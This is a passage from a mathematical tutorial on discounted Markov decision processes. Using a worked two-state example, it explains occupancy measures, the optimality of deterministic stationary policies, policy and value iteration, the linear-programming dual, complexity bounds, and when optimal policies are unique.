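Both have an expected return of 13.64. The match preserves the expected reward at each time, and therefore the expected return, but not the spread of returns. An agent that cares about the spread has a different problem. For one such risk-sensitive objective, *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) proves that some optimal Markov policy eventually stops depending on time, which is weaker than being stationary from the start.

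Derman and Strauch call Markov policies "memoryless", the word that *The Fundamental Theorem* uses for stationary ones. They studied long-run frequencies rather than discounted rewards, and their proof doesn't use a discount factor. The same Markov policy therefore matches π's value for every γ, and even for rewards that change over time. In *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk (1975) relied on their theorem and a later generalisation to consider only Markov policies in problems with undiscounted total rewards.

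An agent might also toss a fair coin before the run to choose between stay/stay and go/go. This isn't a policy in our sense, because the coin is not part of the history of states and actions. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that there is always an ordinary policy that gives the process the same probabilities. In this example, starting from A, that policy chooses stay or go with probability 1/2 each at time 0 and then repeats that action, since the first action carries the same information as the coin.

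### Trading the clock for chance

A stationary policy can't match a Markov policy at every time, but it can match the discounted totals. For a given start s₀, the occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

This is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the two-state example. A policy's value is a weighted sum of them:

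v^π(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) × d(s, a).

This is the expected return with the rewards grouped by state and action instead of by time. We can regroup the infinite sum without changing its value because the rewards are bounded and the weights γ^t have a finite sum. Two policies with the same occupancy measure from s₀ therefore have the same value from s₀.

The *stay-once policy* starts in A, stays once, then goes to B and stays there for ever. It earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 17.2. It requires a clock or a memory because it acts differently in A at times 0 and 1. Its occupancies are 1 for staying in A, 0.9 for going in A, and 0.81/0.1 = 8.1 for staying in B. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.9 + 2 × 8.1 = 17.2 again.

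To build a stationary policy σ with the same occupancies, we choose actions in proportion to them:

σ(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s), where d(s) = Σ_a d(s, a).

If d(s) = 0, any action will do. In A the total is 1.9, so σ stays with probability 1/1.9 = 10/19 and goes with probability 9/19. In B it always stays. If n is the expected discounted number of visits to A under σ, then n = 1 + 0.9 × (10/19) × n, so n = 1.9. Splitting these visits in the ratio 10 to 9 gives 1 for staying and 0.9 for going. The discounted visits to both states total 10, so the remaining 8.1 are for staying in B.

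*The Fundamental Theorem* gives this formula for any finite MDP, with a hint in place of a proof. The proof starts from an equation that the occupancies of every policy satisfy, whether or not the policy has a memory:

d(s′) = [1 if s′ = s₀, otherwise 0] + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a).

The first term counts the start. The second counts all later arrivals in s′, each of which follows some action in some state one step earlier and so carries one more factor of γ. By the definition of σ, d(s, a) = d(s) × σ(a | s), and substituting this gives

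d(s′) = [1 if s′ = s₀, otherwise 0] + γ Σ_s d(s) × P_σ(s′ | s),

where P_σ(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under σ. The state occupancies of σ itself satisfy the same equations. It remains to check that the equations have only one solution.

Let e(s) be the difference between two solutions. The start term cancels, leaving e(s′) = γ Σ_s e(s) × P_σ(s′ | s). Taking absolute values and summing over s′ gives Σ|e(s′)| ≤ γ Σ|e(s)|, because the probabilities sum to 1. Since γ is below 1, every e(s) must be 0. The policies π and σ therefore have the same state occupancies, and multiplying these by σ(a | s) gives the same occupancies for each state and action.

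The result also holds outside finite problems. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states it for a much larger class of state spaces, building on work by Borkar (1988) and by Feinberg and Rothblum (2012). Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, also cover undiscounted problems, under a technical condition that always holds when γ is below 1. Their practical motivation is that learning programs often train on data from many policies, while many theorems assume the data came from a single stationary policy.

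Suppose that half the runs in a data set follow stay/stay and half follow go/go, all starting in A. The average occupancies are 5 for staying in A, 2.63 for going in A and 2.37 for going in B. The matching stationary policy therefore stays in A with probability 19/29, or about 0.66. Its value from A is 12.11, halfway between 10 and 14.21. The probability of staying is above 1/2 because the runs that follow stay/stay spend more time in A and so account for more of the choices there. Staying with probability 1/2 would give a value of 12.76 instead of 12.11.

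As Laroche and colleagues emphasise, policies with the same occupancies can produce different runs. The stay-once policy stays in A exactly once in every run, but the stationary policy that matches its occupancies leaves immediately with probability 0.47, stays exactly once with probability 0.25, and stays longer with probability 0.28. If the stationary policy stays k times, its return is 10 + 8 × 0.9^k, and these returns average 17.2. The matching policy also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, it would stay in A with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 instead of 10/19.

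### Removing chance

The stationary match σ may randomise, but we have shown that some deterministic stationary policy dominates every randomised stationary one, because an average of action values never exceeds the largest of them.

Occupancies show the same thing as a straight line. Consider agents that start in A and always stay once they reach B, and let x be the occupancy of staying in A. The discounted visits to A come to 1 + 0.9x, so the occupancy of going in A is 1 − 0.1x. Staying in B has the remaining 9 − 0.9x. The value is therefore

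x + 2 × (9 − 0.9x) = 18 − 0.8x.

Each unit of x, the discounted number of stays in A, lowers the value by 0.8. Staying once gives x = 1 and a value of 17.2, while staying for ever gives x = 10 and a value of 10. The value is linear in x, so it is highest at an endpoint, here x = 0, where the agent always goes. Randomising only produces points between the endpoints, so it cannot give a higher value.

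If a stationary policy stays in A with probability p, then x = p/(1 − 0.9p), so the value isn't linear in p. One reason to work with occupancies rather than action probabilities is that maximising the value over occupancies is a linear problem.

Let g be the best deterministic stationary policy. For any policy π and any start s₀, we now have

v^π(s₀) = v^σ(s₀) ≤ v^g(s₀).

So g dominates π. The argument assumes that the agent can maximise its expected return without constraints. *Dealing with observations*, a chapter of the same lecture notes as *Infinite horizon MDPs*, says that randomising may help under constraints, and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes constraints under which memory helps too.

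### The match works for one start at a time

The construction is limited because the stationary match σ depends on s₀. The policy with values (18, 12) from the previous section goes at time 0 and then stays for ever in the state it has reached. We call it the *move-once policy*.

No stationary policy has the values (18, 12). If one did, its value from A would be a weighted average of the value of staying, 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, and the value of going, 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Both are below 18, so their weighted average cannot be 18.

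The formula gives a different stationary policy for each start state. Starting from A, the move-once policy has an occupancy of 1 for going in A and 9 for staying in B, so the matching stationary policy goes in A and stays in B. Its values are 18 from A and 20 from B. Starting from B, the move-once policy has an occupancy of 1 for going in B and 9 for staying in A, so the matching stationary policy stays in A and goes in B. Its values are 10 from A and 12 from B. Each stationary policy has the same value as the move-once policy only from the start state used to construct it.

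This doesn't affect the conclusion, because g does at least as well as every stationary match from every starting state. Here g is go/stay, and its values (18, 20) are at least as high as (18, 12) in both states. The matching argument alone shows only that stationary policies are enough from each starting state separately. We need the previous section's result to get a single policy that is best from all of them.

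### A direct proof

We can avoid these replacements by comparing an arbitrary policy with the solution w of the Bellman optimality equation. Define the *gap* of an action a in a state s as

gap(s, a) = w(s) − [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′)].

The expression in square brackets is the lookahead score of a, and w(s) is the best score in s, so a gap is never negative. In the two-state example, w = (18, 20). Going in A and staying in B each have a gap of 0. Staying in A has a gap of 18 − 17.2 = 0.8, and going in B has a gap of 20 − 19.2 = 0.8.

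Now let an agent follow any policy from s₀, and write S_t and A_t for its state and action at time t. After any history, the definition of the gap gives

r(S_t, A_t) = w(S_t) − γ × (the average of w over the next state) − gap(S_t, A_t).

We take expectations, multiply by γ^t, and add up the equations for times 0 to T − 1. Each term in w, apart from the first and last, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The expected discounted reward over the first T steps is therefore

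w(s₀) − γ^T × E[w(S_T)] − Σ_{t<T} γ^t × E[gap(S_t, A_t)].

The middle term is a discounted remainder. It tends to 0 as T grows, because w is bounded and γ^T tends to 0. This leaves

v^π(s₀) = w(s₀) − Σ_t γ^t × E[gap(S_t, A_t)].

The gaps are never negative, so v^π(s₀) ≤ w(s₀) for every policy π and every starting state s₀. We never assumed that π was stationary, Markov or deterministic. Since go/stay attains w from both states, it is optimal among all policies.

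The equation also shows exactly how much value a bad policy loses. In the example, the loss is 0.8 times the discounted number of mistakes, where a mistake is staying in A or going in B. Starting from B, the move-once policy goes in B once and then stays in A for ever, so it makes 1 + 9 = 10 discounted mistakes and its value is 20 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. Starting from A, the coin-tossing policy with a memory makes 5.45 discounted mistakes on average, so its value is 18 − 0.8 × 5.45 = 13.64.

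Sudderth organises the proof differently in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, splitting a policy into its first action and a "conditional plan" for everything afterwards. The plan may remember the first step, but it is still a policy, so its value from the next state is at most v*. The value of any policy from s is therefore at most the best lookahead score on v*, which proves that v* ≤ T v* with v* defined over all policies from the start. For the reverse inequality, Sudderth combines the best first action with a nearly optimal plan for each possible next state. Then v* = T v*, and since the optimality equation has only one solution, v* = w.

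*Infinite horizon MDPs* instead stops the process after T steps and bounds the later rewards. In the two-state example, an agent starting from A can earn at most about 17.90 in 50 steps. Later rewards add at most 30 × 0.9^50, or about 0.15, so no policy of any kind can earn more than about 18.06 from A. As T grows, this bound falls to 18.

### Why the agent can forget the past

We use the Markov property in each proof when we write P(s′ | s, a) without mentioning how the agent reached s. If rewards or next-state probabilities depended on the route to s, an action's gap would too, and the best action in s could change from one visit to the next. This can happen with the earlier machine if its state is recorded only as "running", because its chance of failing depends on its last service.

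David Blackwell studied whether memory helps in *Memoryless strategies in finite-stage dynamic programming* (1964). According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, he considered someone who observes a pair (x, y), chooses an action a, and receives an income u(y, a) that doesn't depend on x. He asked whether there is any point in letting the choice depend on x. In his formal version of the question, using x can help in some cases. But he showed that it is "pointless" if the pair is drawn from a known probability distribution, and he applied this result to decision problems with finitely many steps.

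*Dealing with observations* proves a slightly more general version for finite sets, in which the income may also depend on an unknown quantity, as long as x carries no information about that quantity once y is known. A rule that uses only y can pick, for each y, an action with the highest expected income given y. A rule that also uses x has the same actions available, with the same expected incomes, so it can't do better for any pair (x, y).

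In an MDP, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history gives no further information about the next state. So at the last step before a deadline, the agent can ignore the past. The value of reaching that step then depends only on the state, so the agent can also ignore the past one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

The proofs also assume that the agent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Hordijk calls this the "product property" of the set of decision rules. Without it, the agent might be unable to take the best action in every state, as with the list of three policies that omitted go/stay.

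### Why the agent can ignore the clock

Even when the past is irrelevant, the time may matter. Suppose that the two-state example stops after a fixed number of steps. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts, so the best rule is stay/go. To find the best rule for two steps, we add to each immediate reward 0.9 times the best one-step value of the next state, and we continue in the same way for longer deadlines. The scores are:

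| Steps left | Stay in A | Go in A | Stay in B | Go in B | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | stay/go |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | go/stay |
| 3 | 3.43 | 4.23 | 6.23 | 5.43 | go/stay |

In both states, the best choice depends on D, the extra value of being in B rather than A at the next step. Ending the step in B instead of A lowers the immediate reward by 1 and adds 0.9 × D, so it is better only if 0.9 × D is above 1. With one step left, D is 0 because nothing follows. With two steps left, D is 3 − 1 = 2. Once the best rule is go/stay, both states lead to B and differ only by the immediate reward of 2 for staying in B, so D remains 2 for all longer deadlines.

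With a deadline of ten steps, the best policy therefore follows go/stay nine times and then stay/go once. No stationary policy can do this, because the agent has to stay in B at one time and go at another. An agent that always follows go/stay receives 2 instead of 3 at the last step, which lowers its total discounted reward by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With a deadline of fifty steps, the loss is only about 0.006, so knowing the time still helps, but less as the deadline gets further away. Derman and Strauch note that deterministic Markov policies are the ones of interest in finite-horizon problems.

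Without a deadline, there are always infinitely many steps left. *Infinite horizon MDPs* points out that the problem ahead of the agent is then the same at every step, so a rule that is best at one time should also be best at any other. A random deadline need not make the best rule depend on time. For example, γ = 0.9 can be interpreted as a one-in-ten chance that the run ends after each step, in which case an agent that has survived for fifty steps faces the same prospects as one that has just begun.

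The rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor must also stay the same over time. Furukawa, in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, attributes the existence of stationary optimal policies in discounted problems to transition laws that don't change. A changing discount factor can have the same effect as a deadline. Suppose the factor is 0.4 for the first step and 0.9 for every later step. The values after the first step are still (18, 20), so D is 2, but 0.4 × 2 is less than 1. The best policy therefore uses stay/go at time 0 and go/stay afterwards.

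Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, remarked that in the work of Howard and Blackwell it "seems to be assumed" that an optimal policy repeats the same decision rule, and gave a proof for γ below 1. He considered only deterministic Markov policies, which are sequences of decision rules d₁, d₂, d₃, …. Suppose that such a sequence is optimal. It is then at least as good as its tail, d₂, d₃, …, so using d₁ once and then the whole sequence is at least as good as using d₁ once and then the tail. The latter is the original sequence. By the postponement argument, using d₁ forever is at least as good as the original sequence, so it is also optimal.

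Ogawara couldn't draw the same conclusion when he ranked policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. The two-state example shows why. An agent that uses stay/go once and go/stay ever after soon reaches B and remains there, so its long-run average is 2, the highest possible. An agent that keeps repeating the first rule, stay/go, ends up in A forever and averages 1. With discounting, an optimal policy can't begin with a poor step because that step lowers the value, whereas a single step has no weight in a long-run average.

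## Finding the optimal policies and telling whether there is only one

An agent looking for the best policy of any kind only needs to search the deterministic stationary policies, and it can recognise an optimal one from that policy's own values. A stationary policy π is optimal exactly when v^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, v^π = T v^π, because v* is the equation's only solution.

The test also works for policies with memory, because the reason behind it doesn't depend on π being stationary. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz include this general form in their machine-checked proof. The start-dependent policy, with values (14.21, 20), fails the test in A, where going scores 18.

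### Policy iteration

A policy that fails the test can be improved in the states where it fails. Howard's policy iteration does this by repeating two steps. It first finds the current policy's values by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Then, in each state, it uses those values to compute the lookahead scores and switches to the action with the highest score if that score is higher than the current action's. If no state has a better action, the policy passes the test and the method stops.

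Suppose we start with stay/go, whose values are (10, 12).

| State | Score of "stay" | Score of "go" | Current action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | stay | go |
| B | 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 | go | stay |

The action changes in both states, so the new policy is go/stay, with values (18, 20). In the second round, neither state has a better action. One round of improvement was enough to get from the worst of the four policies to the best.

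After an improvement, following the new policy for one step and then receiving the old values is worth at least as much as following the old policy in every state, and strictly more wherever the action has changed. By the postponement argument, the new policy strictly dominates the old one, so the method must stop after finitely many rounds.

The same reasoning applies if the method switches only some of the states that could improve. *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2013) compares Howard's rule, which switches every such state at once, with Dantzig's rule, which switches only the state with the largest gain. From stay/go the gain is 0.8 in both states, so Dantzig's rule could begin with either. It reaches go/stay through go/go if it begins with A, and through stay/stay if it begins with B. Either way it needs two improvements, while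 Howard's rule needs one.

### Value iteration and when to stop it

Value iteration applies T repeatedly without evaluating any policy. It shrinks the error in every round but may never remove it. Policy iteration with Howard's rule is at least as fast per round, because the values of the improved policy are at least T v^π. In the example, applying T once to (10, 12) gives (10.8, 12.8), while one round of policy iteration gives (18, 20). However, policy iteration requires solving a system of linear equations in every round.

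The greedy policy can be optimal long before the values are accurate. The first round from (0, 0) gave (1, 3), which is 17 too low in both states, but the greedy policy for these values is already go/stay, because an error that is the same in every state doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

A good stopping rule should therefore not depend on an error that is the same for every state. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, analyse a rule based on how much each state's estimated value changes in a round of value iteration. The method stops once the largest change M and the smallest change m satisfy M − m ≤ ε(1−γ)/γ. The greedy policy's value is then within ε of optimal from every state.

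To see why, let v be the list before the round and g a greedy policy for v. Each further application of T_g raises the list by at least γ times the previous minimum rise, so v^g is at least T v + γm/(1−γ) in every state. Similarly, v* is at most T v + γM/(1−γ), by the same argument with T and M. The two bounds differ by γ(M − m)/(1−γ), which is at most ε by the stopping rule.

In the second round of the example, both numbers rise by 1.7, so M − m is 0 and the greedy policy is exactly optimal. Each later rise is 0.9 times the one before, so the total rise from (1, 3) is 1.7 + 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.81 × 1.7 + … = 17, which gives v* = (18, 20). Feinberg and He's general bound for ε = 0.01 is 73 rounds.

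### What an error in the values can cost

How much can an agent lose by acting greedily on a list v that differs from v* by at most ε in every state?

Replacing v* by v changes each lookahead score by at most γε. If the agent prefers a worse action to the best one, its mistake can come only from an overestimate of the first score and an underestimate of the second, so the action's gap is at most 2γε. The previous section showed that a policy's loss is the expected discounted sum of its gaps. The loss from any state is therefore at most

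2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.9 the bound is 18ε, and the two-state example shows that it can be exact. In that example, the list (18 + e, 20 − e) overrates A and underrates B.

- In A, going scores 18 − 0.9e and staying scores 17.2 + 0.9e.
- In B, staying scores 20 − 0.9e and going scores 19.2 + 0.9e.

If e is below 4/9, the greedy policy is go/stay and the agent loses no reward. At e = 4/9 the two actions tie in each state, so stay/go is also greedy. It earns 8 less than the optimum from each state, which is exactly 18 × 4/9. An error of about 0.44 in values near 20 can thus reduce the agent's return from A by nearly half.

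Any finite MDP has a similar threshold. Once 2γε is smaller than the smallest positive gap, a greedy policy is optimal. The values therefore need to be more accurate when the second-best actions are closer to the best.

### The linear programme and its dual

The optimality equation contains a maximum, which makes it nonlinear. We can replace it with inequalities. Choose a positive weight μ(s) for every state and

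minimise Σ_s μ(s) v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The constraints mean that v ≥ T v. By the postponement argument, any such v is at least as high as the value of every policy, so v ≥ v*. Since v* also meets the constraints, it is the lowest list that does, so it minimises the weighted sum for any positive weights.

If a is the number in A and b is the number in B, the example has four constraints: a ≥ 1 + 0.9a, a ≥ 0.9b, b ≥ 2 + 0.9b and b ≥ 3 + 0.9a. The third gives b ≥ 20, and the second then gives a ≥ 18. The point (18, 20) also satisfies the other two constraints, so it is the solution.

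Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here there is one variable d(s, a) for each state and action, and the dual is to

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) d(s, a), subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every s′.

These are the previous section's occupancy equations, with the weights μ in place of a single starting state. Solving the original programme gives the lowest values that no policy can exceed, and solving the dual gives the most rewarding way to divide the agent's discounted time among actions.

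Multiplying each gap by d(s, a), adding up and using the dual's constraints gives

Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) = Σ μ(s) v*(s) − Σ gap(s, a) d(s, a).

So the dual's maximum equals the original programme's minimum, and a solution attains it exactly when it assigns zero occupancy to every action with a positive gap. With a weight of 1 on each state, the optimum in the example is 18 + 20 = 38, attained with an occupancy of 1 for going in A and 19 for staying in B. Under go/go, going in B has an occupancy of 10 and a gap of 0.8, which lowers the total by 0.8 × 10 = 8 to 30, the sum of go/go's two values, 14.21 and 15.79.

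The corners of the dual's feasible set correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The simplex method solves a linear programme by moving from corner to corner, and in the dual each move changes the policy's action in one state. Scherrer notes that Dantzig's version of policy iteration is equivalent to this method.

### How long the methods take

An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however large or finely specified the rewards and probabilities are. Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that policy iteration with either rule has this property when γ is fixed. He had already found a strongly polynomial interior-point method in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002). The later result showed that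 policy iteration, by then half a century old, was at least as good in theory.

Scherrer sharpened the bound. For n states and m state-action pairs, Howard's rule needs at most

(m − n) × ⌈log(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ)⌉

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 20 states with 4 actions each and γ = 0.9, this is 60 × 24 = 1,440 rounds.

The bound follows from the gaps. Let L be the largest loss of the current policy from any state. A loss is a discounted sum of gaps, so some action the policy uses must have a gap of at least (1−γ)L. Any policy that uses this action loses at least (1−γ)L from the state where it is taken. Each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest loss by at most γ, so after k rounds the loss is at most γ^k × L. Once γ^k is below 1−γ, no later policy can use that action. This takes at most 24 rounds when γ = 0.9. Every state has at least one action with a gap of 0, so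 there are at most m − n actions to rule out.

The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and this reflects a real weakness of Howard's rule. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct problems with no randomness and at most two actions per state on which the rule takes exponentially many rounds. The policies step through binary encodings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on before reaching the optimum. This is consistent with Ye's theorem because the discount factor in these problems depends on their size. With N states, 1/(1−γ) is 4^N times the largest reward before a final shift, so the earlier bound is also exponential.

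Earlier examples in which policy iteration takes exponentially many rounds relied on random transitions. For deterministic problems with a long-run average objective, *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had proved only that the number of rounds can grow roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Zhong and Ye's results also cover that objective and raise the lower bound to exponential.

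Dantzig's rule does much better on deterministic problems. Post and Ye proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) that the number of rounds it needs has a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on γ. Zhong and Ye describe the difference as a "price" of anarchy. Howard's rule selects the best action for each state as if the actions in the other states were fixed, even though many of them change at the same time. Under Dantzig's rule, the method re-evaluates the policy after every switch.

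These are worst cases. Scherrer reports that policy iteration usually converges in very few rounds in practice. Without any assumption on γ, the upper bound in *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* is about kⁿ/n × k/(k−1) rounds, only a little better than listing all kⁿ policies. With γ fixed, strongly polynomial bounds extend beyond ordinary MDPs. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves one for a class of problems in which the agent knows the transition probabilities only to within given ranges and plans for the worst case within them.

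Value iteration has a different weakness, which appears even when γ is fixed. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows this with a three-state problem. In the starting state, one action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward from this action is 9. Any other action gives a single reward of slightly less than 9 and leads to a state that gives no reward.

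Suppose that the single payment is 8.999. Value iteration starts from zero and includes one more step of the steady income in each round. After j rounds, its estimate for the first action is 9 × (1 − 0.9^j), which doesn't exceed 8.999 until j = 87. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the payment and 9 adds about 22 rounds, so we can make the number of rounds as large as we like without adding a state or an action. Policy iteration finds the better action in one round because it computes the exact value of the steady income.

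Value iteration takes a long time to find an exactly optimal policy only when it has to separate two actions that are almost equally good. If choosing the worse action loses no more than the agent is willing to accept, say 0.001, it doesn't need to separate them. Feinberg and He show that for a fixed γ, a fixed tolerance ε and a fixed range of rewards, value iteration finds a policy within ε of the optimum in strongly polynomial time.

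### All the optimal policies

What if the two actions are exactly equally good? A policy's loss is the expected discounted sum of its gaps. No gap is negative, so the loss is 0 only if every term in the sum is. Call an action *best* in a state if it has the highest optimal action value there, which means that its gap is 0. A stationary policy is optimal exactly when, in each state, it gives positive probability only to best actions. It can mix them in any proportions. A policy with memory is optimal exactly when the same holds after every history that can occur under it. (If γ is 0, only the first action counts.)

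Feinberg and He state the condition for a deterministic policy to be optimal. It implies that the number of optimal deterministic policies is the product of the numbers of best actions in each state. If one state has two best actions and every other state has one, there are two optimal deterministic policies. There are also infinitely many optimal randomised policies, since a policy can choose between the two tied actions with any probabilities. The number of optimal stationary policies is therefore either one or infinite, and they all have the value function v*.

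Three versions of the two-state example show the possibilities.

| Version | Scores in A (stay, go) | Scores in B (stay, go) | Optimal deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, γ = 0.9 | 17.2, 18 | 20, 19.2 | 1 |
| Staying in A pays 1.8, γ = 0.9 | 18, 18 | 20, 19.2 | 2 |
| Original rewards, γ = 0.5 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4 |

In the second version, v* is still (18, 20), since 1.8 + 0.9 × 18 = 18. Go/stay and stay/stay are both optimal, and so is any stationary policy that stays in B and randomises in A. An agent could also stay in A three times and then go, or toss a coin to choose its action on every seventh visit, and its expected return from A would still be 18. The agent's behaviour can differ completely between optimal policies, since from A it leaves at once under go/stay and never leaves under stay/stay.

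Policy iteration doesn't reveal the tie by itself. If it starts from stay/go in this version, it reaches stay/stay, finds no strict improvement and stops without returning go/stay. To find all the optimal policies, we have to use the final values to check which other actions have a gap of 0. This takes no more than one extra round.

In the third version, v* is (2, 4). Every gap is 0, because the extra reward of 1 for the action that leads to A exactly offsets half the difference between 4 and 2. Every policy is therefore optimal, including stay/go, policies with memory and policies that choose at random. The four-sided figure of value functions shrinks to a single point.

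When there are no ties, the optimal stationary policy is unique, but strictly speaking there are still many optimal policies with memory. One example, with the original rewards and γ = 0.9, is the rule "follow go/stay, but if you have ever gone from B, stay in A for ever". It differs from go/stay only after the agent has gone from B, which never happens under either rule, so the two behave identically in every run.

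### When only one starting state matters

If the agent always starts in the same state, optimal stationary policies can also differ in the states it never reaches. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in B should stay there. It never reaches A, so stay/stay and go/stay produce the same run and both earn 20. An agent that starts in A visits both states under go/stay, which is the only stationary policy that earns 18.

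The policy is unique in this weaker sense if there is no tie for best action in the starting state or in any state the agent can reach from it by taking best actions. All policies that are optimal from the start then behave identically, whatever they prescribe elsewhere. If one of these states does have a tie, some optimal policy reaches it and can take either action there.

This is also why the linear programme needs a positive weight on every state. If all the weight is on B, the programme minimises b alone and gives b = 20, but a can be anything from 18 to about 18.89 without violating a constraint. The programme then gives the right value for the starting state but may give a wrong one for a state that the agent never visits. A greedy policy for those values would still be optimal from B.

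### How often ties occur

In the example, raising the reward for staying in A creates a tie there only when the reward is exactly 1.8. More generally, if the transition probabilities and γ are fixed and the reward for each state and action can be any real number, independently of the others, then the set of reward functions that produce a tie has measure zero. It has no volume in the space of all reward functions, just as a line has no area in a plane.

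For the proof, suppose that actions a and b are both best in state s. Choose an optimal deterministic policy π that takes a in s. Since v^π = v*, the tie means that

r(s, b) = v^π(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b) v^π(s′).

The policy π never takes b in s, so v^π doesn't depend on r(s, b), and neither does the right-hand side. With all the other rewards fixed, only one value of r(s, b) satisfies the equation, so the reward functions that satisfy it form a set of measure zero. There are finitely many such equations, one for each choice of π, s and b, so the reward functions that satisfy at least one of them also form a set of measure zero.

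With π = go/stay and b = "stay" in A, the equation gives r(A, stay) = 18 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.8, as expected. With b = "go" in B, it gives r(B, go) = 20 − 0.9 × 18 = 3.8.

If we draw each reward independently from a continuous distribution, the optimal stationary policy is unique with probability 1, but near-ties can still occur. If we draw the reward for staying in A uniformly between 0 and 3 and keep the other rewards at their original values, the values of the two actions in A differ by at most 0.01 about 0.4% of the time. A gap that small may be as troublesome as an exact tie for value iteration and for anyone working with estimated rewards.

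However, people don't choose rewards at random, and the problems they write down often have exact ties, which the notes for *The Fundamental Theorem* call "extremely common". For example, a duplicated action always has the same reward as the original, so the two rewards can't vary independently and the proof doesn't apply.

Rewarding only outcomes has the same effect. In Jamieson's navigation problem, only reaching the goal earns a reward. On a three-by-three grid where the goal is in the top right corner and the run ends there, moving up and moving right tie in each of the four squares outside the goal's row and column, because both bring the agent one step closer. This gives 2⁴ = 16 optimal deterministic policies, and six shortest routes from the opposite corner. Changing the goal's reward from 1 to 1.37 multiplies the value of every route by 1.37 and breaks none of the ties. Breaking them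 would require rewarding something along the way or changing the objective, for example by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for randomising.

### When a learner can be sure

So far the agent has known the rewards and transition probabilities. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) show that if a learner has to estimate them, whether it can ever stop and declare that it has found an optimal policy depends on whether there is only one.

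Their setting has no discounting. They judge a policy first by its *gain*, the long-run average reward per step, and then by its *bias*, the total by which its rewards exceed that average. Further criteria break ties, up to Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. They assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from any state some policy can reach any other, so the learner can't get trapped. The learner observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps recommending a policy.

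A learner is *consistent* if the probability that its recommendation is wrong tends to 0. Boone and Tuynman construct a consistent learner for each of their criteria, whether or not there are ties. Each learner tries actions at random, estimates the MDP from the results, and treats actions as tied if their estimated difference is below a slowly shrinking margin.

Stopping is harder, because the learner must choose a time to stop, be right with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, and do so in every MDP that it considers possible. They prove that a consistent learner can do this in finite time if and only if the MDP has a unique *Bellman optimal* policy. Such a policy satisfies the average-reward version of the optimality equation: in every state, its action maximises the immediate reward plus the expected bias of the next state. The condition is the same whether the learner is looking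 for a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

A learner may be unable to confirm that it has found the policy it wants, even if that policy is unique. Boone and Tuynman's opening example matches ours with a reward of 2 for staying in A and an unknown reward of 2 + θ for staying in B. The best policy is stay/go, which ends in A, if θ is negative, and go/stay, which ends in B, if θ is positive. If θ is exactly 0, both have a gain of 2, but stay/go has the higher bias from either state, so it is the only bias-optimal policy. A learner can recommend it more and more reliably as data accumulates, but no finite amount of noisy data can rule out a tiny positive θ, for which stay/go would be wrong, so the learner can never safely stop.

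The general proof considers a learner that stops after finitely many observations. In a slightly different MDP, it would probably have seen much the same observations and given the same answer, so its answer must be optimal in all sufficiently similar MDPs. If there are several Bellman optimal policies, at least two of them can each become the only optimal policy after an arbitrarily small change to the MDP, so no answer meets this requirement. If there is only one, it stays optimal in all sufficiently similar MDPs, and the learner can stop once its estimates are precise enough to rule out less similar MDPs.

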